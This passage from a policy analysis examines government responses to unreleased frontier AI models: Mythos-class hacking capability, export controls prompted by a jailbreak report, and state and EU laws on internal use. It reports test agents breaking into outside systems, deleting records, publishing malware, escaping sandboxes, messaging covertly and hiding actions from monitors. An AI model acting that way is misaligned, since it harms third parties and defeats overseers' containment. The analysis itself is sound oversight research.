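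Mythos Preview continued to improve after the announcement. In May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

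### Banks, security agencies and Congress

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) made the bank meeting public on April 10. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had arranged it at short notice, although many executives were already in Washington for another event. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same day, and the Bank of England was planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives.

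Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with US officials but no such agreement. Hassett may have been claiming credit for a decision the company had already made, or officials may have had more influence than the company's documents show.

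Other governments noticed too. The European Commission warned of the model's security implications, according to a Politico report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Australia, Anthropic met operators of energy, water and other services to warn them about AI-assisted attacks, but did not discuss Mythos itself. The Department of Home Affairs then prepared briefings for operators, Capital Brief reported.

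American security agencies were in a more awkward position because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the government's response, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) calls the subject a "hot potato" for officials. Officials still negotiated for access, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explains that departments such as Energy and Treasury could use the model to find weaknesses in the systems they help protect.

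Anthropic briefed CISA, the main civilian cyber defense agency, on the model before the launch. But two weeks after the launch, CISA still had no access, although other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA seems to have gained access only around June. Defense One (2026) reports that federal technology leaders had also complained privately that Cairncross's office had not properly briefed them on using the model to scan for flaws.

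In April, Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave classified briefings to the House Homeland Security Committee's staff. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the implications of recent models for critical infrastructure.

### What prompted the response

| Event | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| The capability existed | By February 24, 2026 |
| Outsiders could learn of it | March 26, from the leak; April 7, from Anthropic |
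| The public could use it | Never; a newer model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, from June 9 |
| Government first acted | April 7, with the bank meeting; earlier in private |

The bank meeting took place nine weeks before the public could use any model of this class, and before anyone had reported an attack that used Mythos Preview. The possible explanations for that timing are therefore the capability itself, Anthropic's decision to tell people about it, and press coverage, rather than a consumer product or visible harm.

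Press coverage is the weakest of the three. The March leak drew attention, but no government is known to have acted publicly in the 12 days that followed. Bessent and Powell held their meeting on the day of the announcement, too early for coverage of the announcement to have caused it. Anthropic's private warnings are a more likely cause. The press may have mattered more in countries where officials had received no briefing.

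Disclosure was necessary but not sufficient for a government response. OpenAI had also announced an unreleased model when it reported its olympiad result, and no government is known to have responded. Anthropic's announcement differed because it described a danger to organizations that officials already supervised. Bessent and Powell could tell banks to protect their systems, while the olympiad proofs posed no such danger. The nature of the capability therefore helps explain why officials cared, and Anthropic's disclosures help explain when they acted.

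Anthropic gave the model to several outside testers, including government organizations, before announcing it. This supports the idea that experts and officials can act before the public takes notice, though they did so with the company's cooperation. Consumer products may also have had an indirect effect in Britain, which set up its testing institute in 2023, when ChatGPT and similar products had made AI a political priority.

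If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos Preview, governments might have learned very little about it. The leaked file was a draft of the announcement, so even the leak depended on Anthropic's plan to announce the model. A developer that wanted the model only for its own research would have had no reason to write a launch post, recruit partners or report thousands of flaws to other companies. Employees could still have alerted officials, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to address some risks from internal use, but outsiders could not have relied on finding out.

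In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticized governments for relying on Anthropic's goodwill. It argued that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model, and that relief at the company's choice not to release it was no substitute for regulation. Less than two months later, the US government did force Anthropic to withdraw another model, though on uncertain legal grounds.

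### The June order on early access

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the administration between people worried about cyberattacks and people worried about regulation.

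Trump signed the narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order names no company, but it defines covered models by the same kind of ability that had made Anthropic's Mythos Preview a concern, and SiliconANGLE (2026) discussed the order alongside that model.

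The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers could ask whether a model under development was covered, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

News reports often shortened this to 30 days before release, but developers can share a model with partners long before they release it to the public. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on February 24 and plans to give it to partners on March 17. A full 30 days of government access would begin on February 15, before most of the company's own staff could use the model. These dates are realistic, since many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7.

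The 30 days still count back from the date a company plans to share the model. A company that intended to keep a model to itself would have no such date. It could ask the government to assess the model during development, but the order wouldn't require it to.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic introduced two models on June 9: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same underlying model.

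Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Mythos Preview was not affected.

A report of a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later described the report as Amazon's. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner for Project Glasswing, so a company that had helped test one restricted model contributed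 to the withdrawal of its successors.

On June 26 Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the models no longer needed an export license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had agreed to report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, DW reported.

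The legal basis was new in two ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this appeared to be the first time Commerce had controlled a model itself rather than just its weights or source code. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as a kind of export, although it had taken the opposite view of online software in three published opinions. A bill that would give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

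Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to government control. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June order was voluntary, so it had no such process, and the export controls gave Anthropic no public standard to meet.

### GPT-5.6, the framework and the accord

OpenAI also restricted the launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request rather than under an export order. On June 26 the company said it had previewed its new models to the government and would first release them to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to officials. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" while it helped develop a repeatable process for future releases.

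That process remained largely secret. The agencies' 60 days ran out at the start of August, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests are sound or whether officials treat companies equally. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice, although the order said it would not require licenses.

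There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A published list of hacking exercises could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. Those reasons apply less to basic rules, such as who makes a decision and how a company can challenge it.

On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments with Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

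The accord may cover more of what companies do internally than the June order does, because an auditor could examine how a company uses its models before release. That depends on what the auditors can see and whether anyone acts on their findings. The accord also can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone, because by September the companies had disclosed that agents in their tests had broken into outside systems.

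### Why release still mattered

The government's most forceful action was a binding order concerning Fable 5, issued within three days of the model's public launch. Anthropic was by then describing Fable 5 as a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Dozens of organizations had already been using Mythos Preview for more than two months without any known binding order concerning that model.

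This is some evidence for a weaker version of the consumer-product claim, in which officials notice unreleased models but use their strongest powers on released ones. The reported jailbreak could also explain the order, because it gave officials a specific problem to act on. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was never a consumer product, and this suggests that the number of users was not Commerce's only concern.

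The export controls briefly restricted use of the models inside Anthropic. They covered all foreign nationals, so the company's foreign employees could not use the models until the Commerce Department exempted them. The restriction depended on an employee's nationality, not on what the employee was doing with the model. An American employee could have given an agent broad access to Anthropic's systems without violating the order.

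Even some proposals for stronger powers focus on release. Just Security's plan would let regulators test a model and stop its deployment if the risks were too great, but only when a developer wanted to make the model broadly available, to avoid interfering with research. Such a power could have prevented a reckless release of Mythos Preview, but it would not have covered the six weeks of internal use, which had worried Anthropic enough to introduce the 24-hour review.

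### Whether delaying release makes AI safer

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published around the end of June 2026 on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that holding models back can make the most serious risks worse. It is mainly about the possibility that an AI system, or a small group controlling one, could seize power.

The argument starts from a danger much like Apollo Research's loss-of-control scenario, in which a model with hidden goals influences the successor it helps to build. A safety check at release could then come too late, because the successor may be good enough at deception to pass, or the company may face heavy competitive pressure to release it anyway. Delaying the release also doesn't stop the first model from helping to build the second.

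Delay also leaves everyone else further behind. While the company's staff work with its best model, outside researchers cannot study it, other organizations cannot use it to defend themselves, and voters and politicians know less about what AI can do. The essay suggests that a limited program such as Project Glasswing misses most of the benefits of release. It recommends that companies delay release only if they also slow development and internal use, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

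People who favor delay have a strong reply in this case, because early access lets defenders repair important software before criminals get a similar tool. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could have the advantage at first. The early-access period resembles the "adaptation buffer" that Acharya and Delaney described, except that Anthropic created it deliberately.

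The essay accepts part of this reply. It agrees that delaying release probably reduces the misuse of dangerous models in the short term, and adds that early release has another major drawback, since competitors can use a public model to speed up their own research. It also concedes that a delay might be a political step towards slowing internal use. It disagrees mostly about which danger matters more. Waiting helps keep models away from criminals who would use them to hack hospitals, but the essay gives more weight to the risk that an AI system corrupts its successors during the wait.

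Events since April give each side some support. Defenders' head start was valuable but may have been short, because by June Anthropic was pointing out that widely available models such as GPT-5.5 could find some of the same flaws as Fable 5. The gap was also smaller than the essay's "4 months and counting" suggests, because that figure covers only Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release on June 9, 15 weeks after it began using Mythos Preview internally. But its staff had Mythos Preview throughout that period, and the company had finished a newer model by the end of it.

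The essay favors publicly releasing models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. Mythos Preview shows a difficulty with this policy. Anthropic learned much of what the model could do by testing it after internal use had begun, so an immediate release could have given the public a powerful hacking tool before the company understood it. The essay acknowledges that internal use can help a company assess a model, but it favors starting with work less sensitive than building the next model.

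## Test agents that broke into outside systems

Governments responded to Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it might do. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had already broken into other organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The agents ran in test environments, without the safeguards that the companies add to public versions. No consumer product was involved, so the case is a good test of whether harm alone can draw governments' attention.

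### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. From July 9 to 13, AI agents broke into part of the site's systems, until Hugging Face's security team cut off their access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found unauthorized access to some internal data and credentials, but no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had told law enforcement, but did not yet know which model had powered the agents.

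OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family of models that OpenAI had begun giving to selected partners in June, also took part.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The company connected the two events the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role in a first post on July 21. There, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, but readers could easily miss that Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion first.

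More details came out over the following weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI updated its post at about the time Hugging Face published a 23-page report. In the update, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. In September, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited outside researchers who had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website and used it for weeks to communicate.

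### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records from 141,006 of its own test runs. Within a day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and an outside contractor had misunderstood each other and left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

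The three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the tests took place before deployment. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 became products, though Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most damaging because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran. The research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

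Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing records for an independent review by METR. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation, which had been prompt but too favorable to its models. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to training failures, because the models seemed to think the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that defense and blamed reckless behavior and biased reasoning as well as the faulty setup. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

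### The four dates

The table adds when each affected party learned of the intrusion.

| Event | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability existed | By May 2026, when agents first got around internet restrictions | By April 2026 | By January 2026 |
| The affected party learned of it | By July 13; of OpenAI's role, July 20 | From July 27, when Anthropic began contacting the organizations | By September 9 |
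| Outsiders could learn of it | July 16; of OpenAI's role, July 21 | July 30 | September 9 |
| The public could use it | Never in this form; GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | Never in this form; Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Never in this form |
| Government first acted | July 31, with a House letter | August 10, with a House letter | No separate action known |

Reuters reported the fourth case on the day Anthropic disclosed it, about eight months after it happened.

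### Whether the companies had to disclose

Neither company's announcement cited a legal duty to publish, so both disclosures seem to have been voluntary. However, the companies were under different amounts of pressure.

Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It could not name OpenAI, so it did not force OpenAI to come forward. But staying silent would have been risky once OpenAI knew the source. OpenAI might also have discovered the intrusion without Hugging Face, since the July 19 alert came from activity inside OpenAI's own network.

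Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent, because the two organizations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. But it began its search only because OpenAI had gone public. A victim that detected and announced an attack may therefore have led indirectly to the discovery of four more.

### Congress and the containment proposal

The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the earliest known official response, a letter to OpenAI dated July 31. It came from Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, who had helped lead the hearing on Claude Code, and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. They asked for a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

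State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on August 4, asking it to preserve its records. They argued that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Officials can therefore try to use consumer law even when the system is not a consumer product.

Twenty-nine House Democrats asked OpenAI on August 10 to release its logs and say whether it had detected the breach before or after Hugging Face did. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Democrats wrote to Anthropic the same day and called for hearings. OpenAI replied by referring the members to its published reports and to independent research, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the request.

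The most specific legislative proposal concerned the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the oversight of frontier models. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but had not written it in response. The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

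Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said on August 24 that he wanted to add explicit rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. The bill already relied on outside evaluations, audits and incident reports, and Subramanyam said it "assumed" containment would be part of this work. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he was still seeking advice on how to write the rules. He hoped a committee would consider the bill in September.

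That does not seem to have happened. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with only its original text and no action since July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. No later progress on the containment proposal is publicly known.

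### The European Commission's questions

In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, revealed that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organizations in the EU.

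Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

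The AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that happened during testing. But Bloomberg's sources said the companies might have failed in their duty to assess risks, even though the incidents occurred during internal research.

The exemption probably helps OpenAI most, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. It is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already supplying to customers. Anthropic is somewhere in between, since it was testing some of its models in preparation for release. A company could call such testing research, while the Commission could call it part of bringing a product to market. The dispute is unresolved, and the Commission may still decide not to open an investigation.

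### How well harm explains the response

The consumer-product explanation fits this case poorly. A model that nobody outside OpenAI could use had done most of the damage, yet members of Congress wrote to OpenAI 10 days after it disclosed its role, slightly faster than they had written to Anthropic about Claude Code.

The harm explanation fits the timing well. The harm was limited, with no reported injuries or lasting disruption to Hugging Face's service, so having an outside victim may have mattered more than the amount of harm. Hugging Face gave officials an account that did not come from OpenAI, which raised the awkward question of why the victim had noticed first.

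However, the disclosure explanation predicts the same timing, because officials learned of the harm from announcements. In April, by comparison, Anthropic reported an escape without a victim, in which Mythos Preview got out of a test environment and reached the internet. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the testers had told the model to try to escape, but it also published details of what it had done. Officials were already worried about Mythos Preview that month, but the push to put containment rules into the FRONTIER Act came only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

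This suggests that a known technical problem can become a legislative proposal once it has a victim. The evidence is not conclusive, because an escape that testers request is less alarming than one they do not expect. Subramanyam also had a suitable bill to amend by August, the FRONTIER Act, which did not exist in April. That timing resembles what John Kingdon called a policy window.

Harm also did not lead to strong action. Four months after the disclosures, Congress had produced letters and an unfinished proposal, and the Commission had asked questions under an existing law. The AI Office's new enforcement powers, which began on August 2, may have prompted the EU's response as much as the incidents did.

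### Incidents that stay inside a company

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems. By May 26 agents in training had found unintended ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On June 27 a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the company then found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

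The public learned most of this on August 26, from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI might never have published these details if the agents had stayed within its own network. No government is known to have acted before the outside intrusion, although earlier events had already shown that the company could not reliably contain its agents.

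If officials respond mainly to victims, they will tend to miss this kind of incident, even though it can be serious. On July 19 the agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. For anyone worried about AI interfering with the development of its successors, that may matter more than the data taken from Hugging Face. Anthropic's cases show that incidents with an outside victim can also go unnoticed, because an organization may not know that an agent has broken in.

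Publishing every internal failure would be unwise, because companies run enormous numbers of tests and early publication could reveal flaws that others have not yet repaired. Confidential reports to a government body would avoid some of these problems, and the FRONTIER Act would create a channel for reporting critical incidents. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's public policy manager for AI, has called for standard disclosure requirements. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what to report and when, but this commitment is voluntary.

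## What the law requires for models that have not been released

The dispute over whether the AI Act covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests is about a legal trigger, the event that makes a duty apply. Hiring a first employee, for example, makes a business responsible for payroll taxes. The most common trigger in AI law is release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product law, which assumes that companies finish developing a product before putting it into use, that the danger comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when the product reaches the market. None of these assumptions holds for a model that its developer uses every day and never sells.

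A legal duty can also start before a model is released, such as when a company uses a certain amount of computing power in training, when its staff begin relying on the model, or when something goes wrong. Duties can also depend on the company instead of the model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating the large businesses that build the most powerful models, because rules tied to a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way.

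In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules for internal use of AI models: the laws' scope is unclear, they check systems only at fixed points even though the systems change constantly, and regulators lack the information to know where to look. Since then, Illinois has passed a law, members of Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

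### Six months inside one company

Suppose a company called Alder, with offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin, trains a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations. Alder had revenue of $6 billion last year and has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years.

In January 2027, Alder's researchers start using the model to write code for experiments and prepare training data for its successor. In March, they train the model further on the company's private software and let it start training runs by itself. In April, it hides some of its actions from Alder's monitoring system. In May, thieves copy its weights, but nobody is hurt. At the end of June, Alder switches to the successor. Alder has never sold the old model or told the public about it.

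| Law | Routine report on internal use | Deadline after a serious incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general description of how the company manages risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services |
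| New York, RAISE Act | The same, or on another agreed schedule | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Regular summaries, probably from January 2028 | 72 hours | State emergency agency; also the attorney general for incidents |

In California and New York, a company that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

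### The European Union

The AI Act probably covers Alder's model. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use", but its rules for general-purpose models refer only to models placed on the market. Under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Alder did this when it connected the model to its code and tools and let staff in Dublin use it. Kwon and Casper, who take this interpretation from the researcher Matteo Pistillo, acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. Recitals are also not legally binding on their own.

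Alder might claim the research exemption, which covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model built to study how deception arises. Kwon and Casper think preparing the next commercial model should not qualify. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service, so it would end when the researchers began to rely on the model.

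The details of Alder's duties come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they define their own levels of acceptable risk, so Alder could decide that a model used only by its staff needs fewer precautions.

It is also unclear what information the AI Office would receive about an unreleased model. The code requires a company to submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal systems the office would mainly receive the company's general risk framework. But if the recital brings Alder's model under the Act by treating it as placed on the market, Alder should arguably have to submit the detailed report too. The Commission could improve transparency considerably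 by saying which interpretation is right.

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so Alder would never have to publish the report that accompanies a new model's release. Other duties still apply because its revenue is above the $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer" in both states. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state.

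New York's duties can begin before a model is finished. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that will pass the computing threshold. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Alder's researchers begin work just after that date.

Under both laws, a company's framework must describe a review of the risks before the company decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Alder could call the first month a trial and then add a few more researchers each week, without ever making a distinct decision to use the model extensively. Kwon and Casper noticed this problem in January 2026, and New York's amended text still has it.

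The summaries do not include the underlying test results. New York asks for a summary of "any assessment", so the state will learn more from companies that assess their models often. Both states keep the summaries confidential, although officials may pass them to other public bodies. By July 2027, a few officials in Sacramento and New York might have read two short documents about Alder's model, but the public would not know that it had existed.

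The April incident must be reported in New York only if the model's deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Alder would be the first to judge whether hiding a few actions met that standard, and it would have an obvious interest in deciding that it did not.

New York treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the May theft would not count. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis, reports that California also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Requiring harm is strange for stolen weights, since the thieves may not use them until months later. The EU's code is stricter because it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they have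 released the model.

Penalties are small for a company of Alder's size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which Alder brings in as revenue in about an hour and a half, and up to $3 million for each later violation. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature. The AI Act's maximum fine would cost Alder $180 million.

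Verification is a greater weakness than the fines. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. Media reports are the least likely of these to help with a model that no outsider has used. So even a law that covers more than consumer products can depend on public visibility for its enforcement.

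### Illinois and outside audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law borrows heavily from the California and New York laws. The state's emergency management agency receives incident reports and regular summaries of internal-use assessments, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

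The main addition in Illinois's law is a yearly audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire independent auditors to check their compliance, and that the law sets rules on the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. The audit requirement is the most important change to the state laws since Kwon and Casper's analysis, which found no independent check on what companies told California or New York.

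The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits and some other duties start only in January 2028. The technology vendor Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) gives the same date for the published framework and the first quarterly summaries. If that is right, Illinois would receive almost no routine information about Alder's model during its six months of use.

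An audit of compliance also has limits. If Alder's framework promised to review the model's permissions once a year, the auditor could confirm that Alder had done so. But SB 315 might not require the auditor to assess whether a yearly review is enough for a model that can start training runs.

### Models that keep changing

By April, the model Alder's researchers began using in January had learned the company's private software and gained the power to start training runs. Companies that sell a model have some reason to keep it stable, because customers complain when an update breaks their software. Internal users can change a model every day, connect it to other models, or make several versions for different jobs.

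California and New York let each developer decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that changes a little each day. No single change seems important, but together they make the system much more capable. Quarterly summaries would catch some of this, but New York lets a company and the state agree on a different schedule, which could be less frequent.

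The EU's code comes closer to solving the problem. It lists events that should lead to a new assessment, including giving the model additional tools or more computing power while it runs. Alder's decision in March to let the model start training runs looks like such an event. But the company has to update its report only if it has reason to think the change has materially undermined its earlier case for safety.

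Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls the project. Such a rule would fit the risk well, but regulators would struggle to check when it applies. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless system that answers millions of routine questions and miss a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

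### Bills in Congress

Federal law does not yet require Alder to report anything about this model as a frontier model. The early-access arrangements that followed Claude Mythos Preview are voluntary. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected subjects, listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted. That law responded to a visible harm rather than to unreleased models.

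The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy ask a developer for code, training data and weights, which is far more than any state receives. But officials would first have to know that Alder had a model that warranted a request. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information to establish that they have the power to demand it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses internal use more directly. Alder would have to publish a framework explaining how it uses risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and "whether to internally utilize such model". The Act omits the word "extensively", so a small trial would count too. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the state laws mostly let companies set their own.

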